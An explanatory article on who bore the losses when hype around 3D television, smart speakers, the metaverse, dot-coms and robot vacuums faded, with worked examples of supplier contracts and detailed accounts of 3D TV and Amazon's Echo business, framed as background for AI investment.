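# Who lost money when consumer technology hype ended: 3D TV, smart speakers, the metaverse, dot-coms and robot vacuums, and what they suggest about AI

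## What a hype cycle is, and who can lose when one ends

A hype cycle is a rise in expectations about a technology well beyond its present use or earnings, followed by a fall. The term comes from a chart that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995, and people now apply it to almost any enthusiasm that grows and then collapses. Economists who study the same events through share prices usually call them bubbles or booms and busts.

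Consumer technology has produced several well-known cases. Television makers sold 3D sets from 2010 and had stopped by 2017. Amazon, Google and Apple sold voice-controlled speakers but struggled to earn anything from them afterwards. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and spent heavily on the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people enter through headsets. In the late 1990s investors put large sums into dot-coms, young companies that did business over the World Wide Web. iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba robot vacuum, went bankrupt in December 2025 even though robot vacuums were still selling.

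A different group lost money each time. In late 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies that train and sell AI models, are buying chips and computing capacity on a very large scale, some of them with investors' money. If the public became less enthusiastic about AI, the developers, their suppliers, or both could lose money.

| Episode | Years | Peak | What happened to use | Who failed or withdrew |
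|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D TV | 2010–2017 | Early 2010s | Disappeared with the feature | Vizio dropped 3D from 2013, LG and Sony in 2017; all three went on selling televisions |
| Smart speakers | 2014 onward | Around 2018–2021 | Continued | Amazon cut jobs in its devices business from late 2022 |
| The metaverse | 2021 onward | Late 2021 to 2022 | Never became large | Microsoft and Disney closed projects in 2023; Meta carried on at a loss |
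| Dot-coms | 1995–2002 | March 2000 | Kept growing | eToys and Webvan went bankrupt in 2001, along with many others |
| Robot vacuums | 2002 onward | 2021, for iRobot's sales | Kept growing | iRobot went bankrupt and passed to its manufacturer |

### Use, revenue and investment

When enthusiasm for a technology falls, three things can fall with it: use, meaning how many people have the technology and how often they use it; revenue, the money sellers take in from it; and investment, the money shareholders, lenders and parent companies put in before it covers its own costs. In the five episodes these mostly did not move together, though talk of a "crash" tends to treat them as one.

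3D television comes closest to a fall in all three. NCSES's *Case study*, a short entry in a table of failed innovations from the US government's science statistics agency, attributes the failure to a lack of demand. Viewers had to wear special glasses, some costing up to $100, which did not work with other brands' sets. They also needed new disc players and cable boxes, and there was little to watch. Even so, households kept buying televisions, so the revenue at stake was the extra a buyer would pay for 3D, a small part of the price of a set.

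In the dot-com crash, by contrast, investment collapsed but use did not. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy in technology companies, peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000 and closed at 1,185 on September 23, 2002. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), put the fall at nearly 77% and the lost market value at $4.4 trillion. Over the same period, more people went online, and American online retail sales rose every year. But online advertising revenue shrank in 2001 and again in 2002, which hurt the many sites that had planned to rely on advertising.

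People kept using smart speakers, but they asked for music, timers and the weather, which earned the makers little. Investment fell last, when Amazon began to cut jobs in its devices business in November 2022. The metaverse never had much use. Its revenue came largely from headsets and was small next to the spending, but Meta's advertising business could pay for it, so Meta kept investing for years after the press lost interest.

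Robot vacuums may not have been through a hype cycle at all. Worldwide use and revenue both grew, but iRobot's share of them shrank. The company's revenue dropped from about $1.56 billion in 2021 to about $680 million in 2024 as Chinese rivals took its customers, and Amazon's plan to buy it fell through in January 2024. Expectations had risen too far for one firm, while people buying robot vacuums got better and cheaper machines.

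Falling public enthusiasm is a poor guide on its own to who will lose money. People may use a technology more even as they like it less. Investors may also stop funding a technology while people use it as much as ever.

### Gartner's chart and the evidence for it

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew the first hype cycle chart in 1995. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain how to read it. Time runs along the bottom. The height of the curve stands for visibility, roughly how much attention the technology gets (current versions plot expectations instead). A technology moves along the curve through five stages:

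1. The Technology Trigger. A breakthrough, a demonstration or a press release draws attention, usually before any usable product exists.
2. The Peak of Inflated Expectations. The press takes up the subject and small vendors crowd in. Products are expensive and hard to use, and almost nobody has adopted them.
3. The Trough of Disillusionment. Early trials fail in public, the press turns or goes quiet, and vendors merge or close.
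4. The Slope of Enlightenment. Second- and third-generation products appear, and a wider range of customers works out what the technology is good for.
5. The Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream adoption begins, typically once about 30% of the intended audience has the technology.

The 2003 paper also contains a rough theory of who loses. In this theory, venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, do well to invest while hype is rising and may want to sell some of those stakes at the peak. Later investors can buy cheaply in the trough, after what Linden and Fenn call a "microbubble" has burst. On this account, the losers are the vendors that close and whoever bought shares near the top. The theory is about start-ups and hardly covers parent companies, lenders and parts suppliers, which often bore the losses in the five consumer episodes or decided who did.

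In 2003, Linden and Fenn of Gartner wrote that most technologies would "inevitably" go through too much enthusiasm and then disappointment, but they also listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies basically work, but too few people want them. Others become extinct when a competitor overtakes them. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, repeatedly move between enthusiasm and disappointment. With so many exceptions, it is hard to name a technology whose history would count against the model. Gartner has since softened its wording, giving three to five years as a common time for the whole journey and adding that "some fall off along the way". An analyst speaking in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* accepts that a technology sometimes enters the trough and never comes out.

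3D television never completed the cycle. Gartner published 75 hype cycle reports in 2010, and its headline chart showed 3D flat-panel sets nearing the peak, according to CIO's *3D TVs top hype cycle* (2010). That placement was accurate, but anyone who read the rest of the curve as a forecast would have expected a slope and a plateau that never came.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, published the most direct test of the hype cycle, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), after finding no sign that anyone had reviewed the old charts. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on Gartner's yearly chart of emerging technologies, he could identify only a handful that had moved through the stages more or less in order. The writer David Gerard quotes Mullany's line that the median technology does not obey the hype cycle, and warns that people with a failed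 product like the chart because they take it to mean that success must come next.

Academic studies reach a similar conclusion, more cautiously. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer examined Gartner's energy and utility charts for 2003 to 2009 in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010). In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. They kept the idea of hype but suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the older models of how products spread and mature, without assuming one standard curve.

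These tests track technologies' positions on Gartner's chart from year to year, so they check whether Gartner's judgments are consistent over time but don't measure what the public expected. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus, and in the early stages they rely more on the amount of hype than on the product's maturity. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) makes the related complaint that few studies have validated the model with real-time data, and that stand-ins such as web traffic miss what users felt at a given moment. *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, calls the evidence mixed. Its model links expectations, press attention and technical progress in a feedback loop, and in early runs expectations overshoot much as they do on the chart. This gives good reason to think the pattern is possible, but doesn't show how common it is.

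Goldfarb and Kirsch chose their cases differently, and their choice deals with a problem that affects any list of famous failures. Suppose, they write, that every horse that won the Triple Crown had eaten oats. Nobody should change a horse's diet on that evidence until they know what the losers ate. So they began with major innovations, picked for economic importance whether or not investors had gone wild over them, and then asked which had produced a bubble. The book's introduction describes 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970; the publisher's summary of *Bubbles and Crashes* counts 88 technologies over 150 years. Some set off a bubble and some did not. Four conditions made one more likely:

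- Nobody yet knew which business model would make money from the technology.
- Investors could buy shares in firms whose fortunes depended on it.
- A simple, persuasive story about its future brought people's beliefs into line.
- Many inexperienced investors were buying.

*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) looks at the stock market as a whole and defines a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that erases the gains. It finds that such bubbles are extremely rare and that a boom does not reliably predict a crash.

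The five consumer episodes all fall on one side of this divide, since each is famous for having disappointed someone. They therefore cannot tell us how likely a hyped technology is to end badly, but they can show how the losses spread when one does.

A technology's position on Gartner's chart shows little about whether investment and adoption are growing. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that Gartner had placed generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, past the peak of inflated expectations in its 2024 report, even though investment had reached a new high. With its latest AI chart, Gartner reports that customers now worry about reliability and return on investment, but are adopting AI agents faster.

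### Who can bear a loss

When a technology earns less than people expected, the shortfall has to land somewhere. There are six main candidates.

- Shareholders own whatever is left after everyone else has had their money, so they lose first when a firm fails and can lose all they put in. They cannot lose more than that.
- Lenders stand ahead of shareholders. They have a claim to fixed payments, and they start to lose only when the firm is worth less than it owes. A lender with a claim on particular assets, such as a factory or a stock of goods, stands ahead of one without.
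- Suppliers sell parts, equipment, capacity or manufacturing to the firm that serves the final customer. They can lose future orders, unpaid bills, and the value of any plant they built to meet demand that then went away.
- Complementors make a product that is useful only alongside somebody else's, such as a 3D channel or an app for a voice assistant. They often have no contract with the firm they depend on, and so no claim against it when it changes its mind.
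- Staff lose their jobs, and sometimes savings they held in company shares. More than 100,000 dot-com employees lost their jobs in the ten months from October 2000 to July 2001, according to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*.
- Buyers may own a device that loses its support or has nothing left to play. Their losses are small one by one and seldom show up in anyone's accounts.

How much of the shortfall falls on people other than shareholders depends a great deal on the kind of firm. A pure-play firm gets almost all its income from one technology. Examples are eToys, which sold toys online, Webvan, which delivered groceries ordered online, and iRobot, which sold home robots. A diversified firm, such as Sony, LG, Amazon or Meta, has other profitable businesses that can cover a loss on one technology. Using one business's profits to cover another's losses is called a cross-subsidy.

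Goldfarb and Kirsch consider pure-play firms important because these firms let investors bet directly on a technology. An investor in 1999 could buy internet shares, but one who bought Sony shares in 2011 because they believed in 3D television was also investing in music, films, games and cameras. No share price reflected 3D television alone, so novices could not bid one up and there was none to crash.

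Every firm in the table that went bankrupt was a pure-play, and every diversified firm survived. Diversification may not be the whole explanation, because the bankrupt firms were also smaller, and Webvan and eToys were only a few years old. Many pure-plays also survived. About half of the internet companies in the two samples that strategy+business described were still going years later, and the Chinese firm Roborock, which also relies mainly on robot vacuums, grew while iRobot shrank. Relying on one technology leaves a firm with less to fall back on, which matters only if its main business declines.

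### Orders, contracts and cash

A small example shows how a maker and its supplier share the effects of a fall in sales. The maker sells 1,000 gadgets a month at $100 each. It pays the supplier $60 for the parts in each one and has $30,000 a month in fixed costs, such as rent and salaries, which don't change with sales. Each month it takes in $100,000, spends $90,000 and makes a profit of $10,000.

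Now sales fall by 40%, to 600 gadgets. The result depends on whether the firm can cancel the parts it no longer needs.

| | Normal month | Sales down 40%, parts orders cancelled | Sales down 40%, parts orders binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's revenue | $100,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Paid for parts | $60,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 |
| Fixed costs | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Maker's profit or loss | +$10,000 | −$6,000 | −$30,000 |
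| Supplier's sales | $60,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 |

If the maker can cancel, it loses $6,000 and its supplier loses $24,000 of sales. If it cannot, it loses $30,000 and the supplier loses nothing for now. The contract only determines which firm is out of pocket for the $24,000 of parts that nobody needs.

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy a set amount in future. Makers sign them to get a lower price or to secure scarce parts, and suppliers ask for them before building a new production line. But a commitment means that a smaller fall in sales will cause the maker a loss. With cancellable orders, each gadget sold leaves $40 towards the fixed costs, so the firm breaks even at 750 gadgets and can withstand a 25% fall in sales. With binding orders, it must pay $90,000 however many gadgets it sells, so it breaks even at 900 and makes a loss if sales fall by just over 10%.

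A binding order can waste resources as well as shift losses between firms. Suppose the supplier spends $40 on materials and labour for each $60 set of parts. If the maker cancels 400 sets, the supplier loses $24,000 in sales but saves $16,000 in costs, so it is $8,000 worse off. If the order is binding, the supplier makes the 400 sets anyway and spends the $16,000 on parts for gadgets that nobody has ordered. The maker can store the parts in case sales recover. If sales don't recover, it has to record a write-down, an accounting charge for stock that is worth less than the firm paid for it, long after the cash was spent.

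A maker can honour a binding contract only while it has money. The usual measure of how long its money will last is runway, which is cash in hand divided by cash lost per month. If the maker has $60,000 in the bank and loses $6,000 a month with cancellable orders, its runway is ten months. With binding orders, it loses $30,000 a month and its runway is two months.

So the contract protects the supplier for less time than its term suggests. If the supplier insists on the contract, it collects $60,000 a month for two months, or $120,000, before the maker closes, perhaps leaving a last bill unpaid. If it lets the maker cut its orders to 600 sets, it collects $36,000 a month for ten months, or $360,000, and in that time sales may recover or the maker may find new money. A supplier that understands this will often renegotiate. It may accept smaller orders in return for a higher price, or give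 the maker longer to pay, which makes it a lender as well. It will be less patient if another customer wants the same parts, because then it loses little by ending the deal.

In the first half of 1999, the online grocer Webvan took in $395,000 and lost $35.1 million. It nevertheless signed a $1 billion contract with the construction firm Bechtel for 26 automated distribution centres, modelled on a single unproven one in Oakland. It built three, ran them at 30% to 40% of capacity, and filed for bankruptcy in 2001. The contract's value depended on Webvan's ability to keep raising money, which ended before most of the work began.

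A gadget maker can keep losing money for longer if it belongs to a group with other profitable businesses. If the group earns $50,000 a month elsewhere, it can cover the gadget maker's $30,000 loss and still have $20,000 left. The supplier gets its money in full, the gadgets stay on sale, and people outside the group may not notice the loss. The gadget maker no longer has a runway in the ordinary sense, because the subsidy lasts until the owner decides to stop it. Meanwhile, the group's shareholders bear the loss each month through lower profits. The owner can stop while it still has plenty of cash, in which case suppliers lose their orders without a bankruptcy, on whatever terms their contracts allow.

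Suppliers can fare worse than in this example, where parts orders fall in step with sales. A maker with a full stockroom will use up that stock before it orders more, so its orders can drop much further than its sales, as the makers of telecom equipment found after 2000.

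## 3D television: a feature on sets that sold anyway

Households kept buying televisions whether or not they cared about 3D, and a set needed only a few additions to show it. The companies that promoted 3D television therefore never faced the gadget maker's problem of paying for parts nobody needed.

### How the sets worked and what 3D added to the cost

Each eye sees the world from a slightly different position, and the brain uses the difference between the two views to judge depth. A 3D television imitates this by showing each eye a different picture. Manufacturers did this in two ways.

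- An active-shutter set showed the left-eye and right-eye pictures in turn, many times a second. The viewer wore powered glasses whose lenses darkened alternately, following a timing signal from the set, so that each eye saw only the pictures meant for it.
- A passive set showed both pictures at once, on alternate lines of the screen. A film over the screen polarised the light from odd and even lines differently, and each lens of the glasses let through only one kind.

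Passive glasses were cheap, and owners could use a pair from the cinema (Berman, 2015, *3D Isn't as Dead as You Thought It Was*). But they gave each eye only half the lines of a high-definition screen. Active glasses gave each eye the full picture, but they cost about $150 a pair in 2009 and a little under $50 by late 2012, according to the trade magazine Information Display.

With 3D switched off, either kind of set was an ordinary television. The extra parts were a chip and software that turned a 3D signal into two pictures, according to *Who's watching?*, an Associated Press report (Nakashima, 2012). Active-shutter sets also needed a fast screen, but the better models already had one to make motion look smoother. In 2012 an average 42-inch 3D set cost about $900, some $200 more than a basic set of similar size. Most of the difference paid for other features, because makers put 3D on models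 that also had smoother motion and more efficient LED lighting. Anyone who wanted a big, good television was therefore likely to get 3D with it.

If 3D adds $15 to the cost of making a $900 set and the buyer never uses it, the maker has wasted $15 but has still sold a television. A firm whose product did nothing except 3D would have lost the whole sale. The television maker also cannot recover what it spends on developing and advertising 3D, but none of its factories depend on the feature, and it can leave 3D out of next year's models.

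### The rise, the fall and the withdrawals

James Cameron's 3D film *Avatar*, released in late 2009, persuaded manufacturers that people would want 3D at home. The research firm DisplaySearch counted 2.26 million 3D sets shipped worldwide in 2010, 24.14 million in 2011 and 41.45 million in 2012, according to Advanced Television's *Global 3D TV sales up 72%* (2013). The 3D share of flat-panel shipments rose from 11% in 2011 to 19% in 2012. DisplaySearch counted a further rise to 44.97 million sets in 2013, according to Sports Video Group's *3D TV Sales Up 8.3% in 2013* (2014), although Digital Journal's *3D TV is finally officially dead* says the decline began that year.

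Even so, sales were far below forecasts. DisplaySearch had predicted 91 million 3D sets for 2014, according to Digital TV News' *3D TV Forecast to Reach 3.2 Million Global Shipments in 2010* (2011), and said that manufacturers "really got ahead of themselves in 2010". The market research firm Parks Associates had expected 80% of televisions sold in 2014 to have 3D.

The decline started earlier in the United States. 3D sets accounted for 23% of the money Americans spent on televisions in 2012, 16% in 2015 and 8% in 2016, according to figures from the research firm NPD that the technology site CNET published in January 2017 in *Shambling corpse of 3D TV finally falls down dead*. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, dates the 23% to 2013, but 2012 is almost certainly right, because Business Insider's *3D TV is officially dead* gives that year and a 2016 CNET report,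 reposted by the blog Techiecamps as *With A Bullet To The Head From Samsung* (2022), also measured the decline from 2012.

These accounts all rely on NPD, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm its figures. A separate estimate for 2012 is consistent with them. The Consumer Electronics Association, the manufacturers' trade body, estimated that Americans bought 5.6 million 3D sets that year, or 18% of all televisions sold, according to ETCentric's *CEA Study Indicates U.S. Adoption of 3D TV on the Rise* (2013). 3D sets could make up 18% of sales by number and 23% by money if they cost about a third more on average than sets without 3D, which is plausible for a feature found mostly on large screens.

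China helps explain why world shipments were still rising while 3D's share of American spending fell. Chinese households moved to digital television later than American ones, so many of them got 3D with their first high-definition set, as an industry consultant told Berman. In 2013, 3D sets made up 45% of the output of the Chinese maker Skyworth, compared with 24% of Samsung's range.

All these figures count sets that could show 3D, but few people used them for 3D. Nakashima reported in September 2012 that fewer than 115,000 American homes were watching 3D channels at any one time, when the country had about 6.9 million sets that could show them. That is less than 2% of the sets, though the viewing figure leaves out 3D discs and games.

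The trade body was much more optimistic. It estimated that 21% of American homes, about 25 million, had a 3D set, and found that 42% of owners watched at least five hours a week. Its own sales figures don't support the ownership estimate. It counted 5.6 million sets sold in 2012, and 3D sets' 8% share of sales in 2011 implies fewer than 3 million that year. TWICE, a trade publication, reported that NPD's total for January 2010 to early 2013 was about 12 million. Many of the supposed owners were presumably mistaken about what their televisions could do, so the viewing hours also deserve little weight.

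Set makers gradually gave up 3D. Vizio, a low-price American brand, dropped it from the new models it announced in January 2014. Panasonic had mostly removed it by then and had admitted that its 3D push "hasn't really worked", according to BuzzFeed News' *CES 2014 is turning into a funeral for 3D* (2014). Sharp followed in 2015. Samsung, the largest maker, left 3D out of its 2016 sets, and LG reduced the share of its models with 3D from 40% to 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *3D television is dead* (2016). LG and Sony stopped in 2017.

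Tim Alessi, LG's director of new product development, told CNET that 3D was "just not a key buying factor when selecting a new TV". LG's evidence also suggested that few owners used it, and the company preferred to work on high dynamic range, which makes the bright and dark parts of a picture more distinct. A source at Samsung similarly said the company made its decision because it wanted to put the resources into internet-connected features.

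Price competition had already been pushing makers to drop 3D. NPD's Ben Arnold wrote in 2013 that brands were looking for features to cut and that 3D was the logical target. 3D had caught on almost exclusively in large televisions, but in the first quarter of that year American sales of sets larger than 50 inches rose by 50%, while sales of 3D sets rose by only 5%. A growing share of large sets therefore lacked 3D. Manufacturers worldwide still shipped 226 million televisions in 2015, 4% fewer than in 2014, according to Digital TV Europe's *IHS: TV shipments fall 4% in 2015*.

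### Why owners did not watch in 3D

NPD found that 70% of people who tried a 3D demonstration in a store were "impressed" or "amazed", as Digital TV News' *Despite Sales Growth, Consumer Engagement with 3D Remains Low* (2012) reported. Yet only 14% of people planning to buy a flat-panel set called 3D a must-have. A demonstration lasting a few minutes tests the picture, but not an evening at home. Sound & Vision's *3D TV Is Dead* describes people at home lying down, looking at their phones, fetching snacks and talking to each other, all of which the glasses make harder.

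The incompatible glasses that NCSES described also discouraged people from buying a set in the first place. When LG moved to passive sets while other manufacturers kept active ones, many shoppers delayed buying because they expected one system to lose, as HD DVD had lost to Blu-ray.

To watch 3D films at home, a household needed a 3D disc player, which cost about $120 in 2012, and discs at about $27 each. Manufacturers hoped to sell more sets by buying exclusive rights to some discs for a year or more and selling them only in bundles with their own equipment. This worsened the shortage of films for owners of other brands. Panasonic's first bundle cost about $2,800 and included *Avatar*, a 50-inch set, a player and two pairs of glasses.

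Live television was expensive to make in 3D. Each camera position needed two cameras on a computerised mount and someone to adjust the angle between them, which could double the crew. Directors held 3D shots for longer because quick cuts made viewers dizzy, so broadcasters had to film the event again for 2D viewers instead of showing them the picture from one of the two cameras. Rob Willox of Sony said in *3-D TV falls flat* (2013), an Associated Press report, "you're not increasing audience share, you're dividing it." With so few people watching, broadcasters had little reason to make more programmes, which in turn gave owners little reason to buy glasses.

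### The losses at Sony and Panasonic

Sony, Panasonic and Sharp lost heavily on televisions while 3D was on sale, but Sony's losses began about six years before 3D arrived. Pete Putman, a display consultant, wrote in Information Display in late 2012 that Sony had not made a profit in the eight years it had been selling flat-screen sets.

Putman traces the trouble to the end of the flat-screen boom. By 2008 most people who wanted a flat screen had one, low-cost brands such as Vizio were forcing prices down, and a recession had begun. Over-optimistic sales forecasts had also left the industry with too many LCD panels. Firms with their own panel plants had large fixed costs to cover as prices fell. Panasonic idled half of its plant capacity, and Sharp sold 46% of the capacity of its newest plant to the chairman of the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai. Fortune's *The major crisis in TV* (2012)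 also cites saturation and falling prices as causes.

World shipments of all televisions also fell, from 254.6 million in 2011 to 238.5 million in 2012, the first decline in more than a decade. The drop was especially sharp in Japan, the home market of all three companies, according to Advanced Television's *Global TV shipments tipped for 2015 recovery* (2013). Shipments of 3D sets still rose by 72% in 2012.

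3D also does not explain which television makers lost money. Samsung and LG sold the most 3D sets in 2012, with 27% and 18% of the market, and were the only television makers that Putman found to be profitable. Sony's share was 7%. The Japanese firms certainly spent money on the 3D campaign, and Panasonic, for example, sponsored 3D coverage of the 2012 Olympics. But according to Putman, the industry turned to 3D because television sales were already in trouble, and 3D failed to revive them.

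### Channels, glasses makers and buyers

Set makers could drop 3D and keep selling televisions, but several 3D channels had opened expecting viewers, and they had nothing else to sell.

The sports network ESPN launched ESPN 3D in June 2010 and produced 380 events for it in three years. By 2013 about 75 million homes could get the channel, but few subscribed, according to Next TV's *ESPN Shutting Down 3D Channel at Year's End*. The audience was too small for the ratings company Nielsen to measure, so ESPN could not tell advertisers how many people had seen their commercials. ESPN made up for this by rerunning the commercials on its ordinary channels, in airtime it might have sold to someone else, so its main business bore part of the cost of 3D. Bryan Burns, who ran ESPN 3D, would not tell Nakashima whether it made a profit.

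AT&T dropped ESPN 3D from its television service in 2011 because too few customers wanted it to justify the $10 monthly charge. ESPN closed the channel at the end of 2013. TV Technology's *Au Revoir, ESPN 3D* reported that the decision coincided with 300 to 400 job cuts at ESPN, some of them at the 3D channel. Sony, which made 3D sets, had sponsored the channel from the start and so paid part of the cost of giving its customers something to watch.

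The closure of ESPN's 3D channel also affected foreign broadcasters that bought its coverage, including Britain's Sky, according to Forrester's *ESPN to close 3D channel* (2013). Sky kept its own 3D channel until June 2015, then offered the films on demand and planned to use the satellite capacity for 4K, the sharper picture format that manufacturers promoted next. According to CCS Insight's *Is This 3D's Mayday?* (2015), the channel came at no extra charge with Sky's family bundle, so closing it cost Sky no 3D subscription fees. The American satellite company DirecTV had cut its 24-hour 3D channel to special events in June 2012, partly because it was showing so many repeats.

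The channels had no protection when the set makers changed their plans, but ESPN, Sky and DirecTV were large businesses that could absorb a failed channel and reuse its staff or capacity. The glasses makers had less room to adjust. Samsung ordered no new 3D glasses from its suppliers when it planned its 2016 range, IBTimes UK reported, citing a Korean news site. In November 2010, X6D, the company behind the XpanD brand of cinema glasses, dropped a plan to create 500 jobs in Maribor, Slovenia. STA's *Tired of Waiting, Firm Shelves Plans to Invest in Maribor* (2010) attributes this to the government's slow decision on an incentive. Most 3D sets had not yet been sold, so the cancelled plan is not evidence of a loss from the collapse of 3D television.

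RealD, a Californian company that licenses 3D technology, came closest to being a company devoted entirely to 3D. It went public in 2010 and was soon worth nearly $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The private equity firm Rizvi Traverse bought it for $551 million in 2016, so investors who had bought near the top and held until the sale lost about 70%.

Most of that loss came from cinemas. RealD's *Form 10-K* (2015), its annual report to American regulators, reports that the company had systems on about 26,700 cinema screens and earned fees per admission, per film or per period. It had made some of its technology available to television makers, but film was its main market, and it acknowledged that audiences had lately been moving back towards 2D. In the first three months of 2015, RealD took in $27.9 million, down from $40.6 million a year earlier, and lost $17.7 million.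 Its shareholders had invested in 3D in general, and cinemas still earned the company money after television makers lost interest.

Each buyer lost a small amount. Their sets still showed ordinary television, and working sets could still show 3D discs. The $200 price gap of 2012 is an upper limit on what they overpaid for 3D, since much of it bought improvements they used every day. 3D disc players could still play ordinary films, but extra active-shutter glasses, which cost about $150 a pair at first, had no other use.

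## Smart speakers: devices in use that earned too little

Television makers such as Sony and LG earn their money when they sell a set, so it mattered little to them whether owners used the 3D glasses. Amazon expected to make nothing on the sale of the Echo, its voice-controlled speaker, and to profit from what owners did afterwards. It could therefore sell enormous numbers of Echos that owners talked to every day and still lose money on them.

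### Amazon's plan

Amazon released the Echo in November 2014. The speaker listens for a wake word, usually "Alexa", the name of its voice assistant. It then sends a recording of the request to Amazon's data centres, where software interprets it and returns a reply. Amazon therefore pays a little for every request for as long as the device is in use.

In 2024 the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents about the business and interviewed people who had worked in it. Its report, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, describes a three-step plan.

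1. Sell the speaker at or below what it cost to make, and sometimes give it away, to get into as many homes as possible.
2. Wait for owners to start shopping by voice and paying for services such as Amazon Music.
3. Credit the devices team with a share of that later spending when judging whether the product was worth its cost.

Google was selling cheap speakers too, and Amazon's staff watched Google's prices closely. One of them recalled talk of whether Amazon was trying to "race Google to the bottom". Dave Limp, who then ran Amazon's devices business, told the Journal in 2019 that "we make money when people actually use the device."

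For the third step, Amazon used an internal measure called downstream impact, which a team of its economists had developed in 2011. It valued a product by what customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying it. This made sense for the Kindle e-reader, because its buyers go on to buy ebooks, and those sales belong to a different department. More than half of Ring video doorbell buyers also bought a security subscription, so Ring hardly needed the measure.

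The Echo had no equivalent of the ebook, so its team had to claim a share of spending that was only loosely connected to it. According to the Journal's sources, the team used the highest estimate when it pitched to senior managers. Two teams could also claim the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership scheme, both teams could count part of the subscription. But a long-time Amazon customer might have joined Prime anyway, in which case neither device had earned Amazon anything extra from the subscription.

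### Timers, music and the weather

In 2018 the consultancy OC&C forecast that voice shopping would grow from about $2 billion a year to more than $40 billion by 2022. But in a 2020 survey by eMarketer and Bizrate Insights, only 2% of respondents said they regularly used voice shopping tools, and 63% had no interest in them (Carpenter, 2022, *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?*). Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought. Both the survey and Amazon's claim can be right if most owners tried it only once. The technology news site The Information reported in 2018 that about 90% of the people who had bought something through Alexa that year had not done so again.

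Voice is a poor way to choose between products. A speaker cannot show pictures or reviews, and a shopper who has to listen to descriptions of six washing powders will probably reach for a phone. Setting a timer or playing a song needs no screen, and voice suits someone with wet hands. Owners used the Echo for tasks like these, most of which were free. Former members of the Alexa shopping team told the Journal that orders placed through the device were not a meaningful source of revenue.

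Amazon tried other ways to earn money from the speakers. It limited advertisements because they bothered users, and its attempts to sell services such as home security through Alexa failed. It could sell Amazon Music subscriptions for about $10 a month, but much of that money goes to record companies. A former senior employee told the Journal that people inside the company worried that 10,000 hires had produced only "a smart timer".

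Voice shopping might not have covered the losses even if it had been much more popular. Amazon's North American business kept 2.6% of its sales as operating profit in 2021. At a profit of 10% on each extra order, well above that, Echo owners would have had to place $50 billion of extra orders a year to cover an annual loss of $5 billion. That is nearly a fifth of the business's sales.

Owners kept using their smart speakers, whereas 3D TV viewers lost interest. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese report of a launch event, gives Amazon Japan's figures for the previous year: more than 520 million hours of music played on Echo devices and more than 2.6 billion commands to lights, air conditioners and other appliances. Few of those commands earned Amazon any money, and each used some computing.

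### The losses and how Amazon covered them

According to the internal documents, Amazon's whole devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. That figure, which headlines often attach to Alexa, includes Kindle, Fire TV, Ring and several products that Amazon later abandoned. It also includes spending on Astro, a $1,600 household robot whose development cost more than $1 billion in total. The documents have no separate figure for the Echo. Kindle and Ring are profitable, so the other products together may have lost more than the business as a whole.

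Cheap speakers alone probably don't explain a loss of that size. The devices business employed more than 15,000 people at its height. If each cost Amazon $200,000 a year, that would be $3 billion a year in fixed costs, on top of any losses from selling Echos at a discount.

The table compares the devices business's losses with Amazon's operating profit (profit before interest and tax) from its annual reports. That profit already includes the losses, so the last column adds them back, assuming Amazon counted costs the same way in its internal documents and public accounts.

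| Year | Amazon's operating profit | Loss on devices | Operating profit without that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $4.1 billion | Not known | Not known |
| 2018 | $12.4 billion | Over $5 billion | Over $17 billion |
| 2019 | $14.5 billion | Over $6 billion | Over $20 billion |
| 2020 | $22.9 billion | Not known | Not known |
| 2021 | $24.9 billion | Not known | Not known |
| All five years | $78.8 billion | Over $25 billion | Over $103 billion |

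Losses on devices used up about a quarter of the profit Amazon would otherwise have earned. The losses were large but never put the company in danger. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other businesses, earned $52.9 billion over the same five years, twice the loss on devices. The Amazon of 2000, which relied on outside money, could not have absorbed such a loss. Shareholders paid through lower profits, but Amazon's share price rose more than fourfold over the period, and probably few of them noticed.

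Amazon reduced its subsidy for devices when its own profits fell. Its operating profit halved in 2022, to $12.2 billion, and its shopping businesses, whose results include devices, together lost more than $10 billion. Andy Jassy, who had built AWS and became chief executive in 2021, was already reviewing each business for profitability. He often asked device managers to show how they would make money without counting downstream impact. In October 2022 Amazon dropped the Glow, a year-old video-calling device that lost money on each sale.

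A month later, according to Carpenter, the New York Times reported that Amazon would cut about 10,000 corporate and technology jobs, with the largest share in devices. Amazon had cut about 27,000 jobs across the company by the spring of 2023, and it cut several hundred more in the Alexa division that November. It also closed Halo, its fitness tracker, that year.

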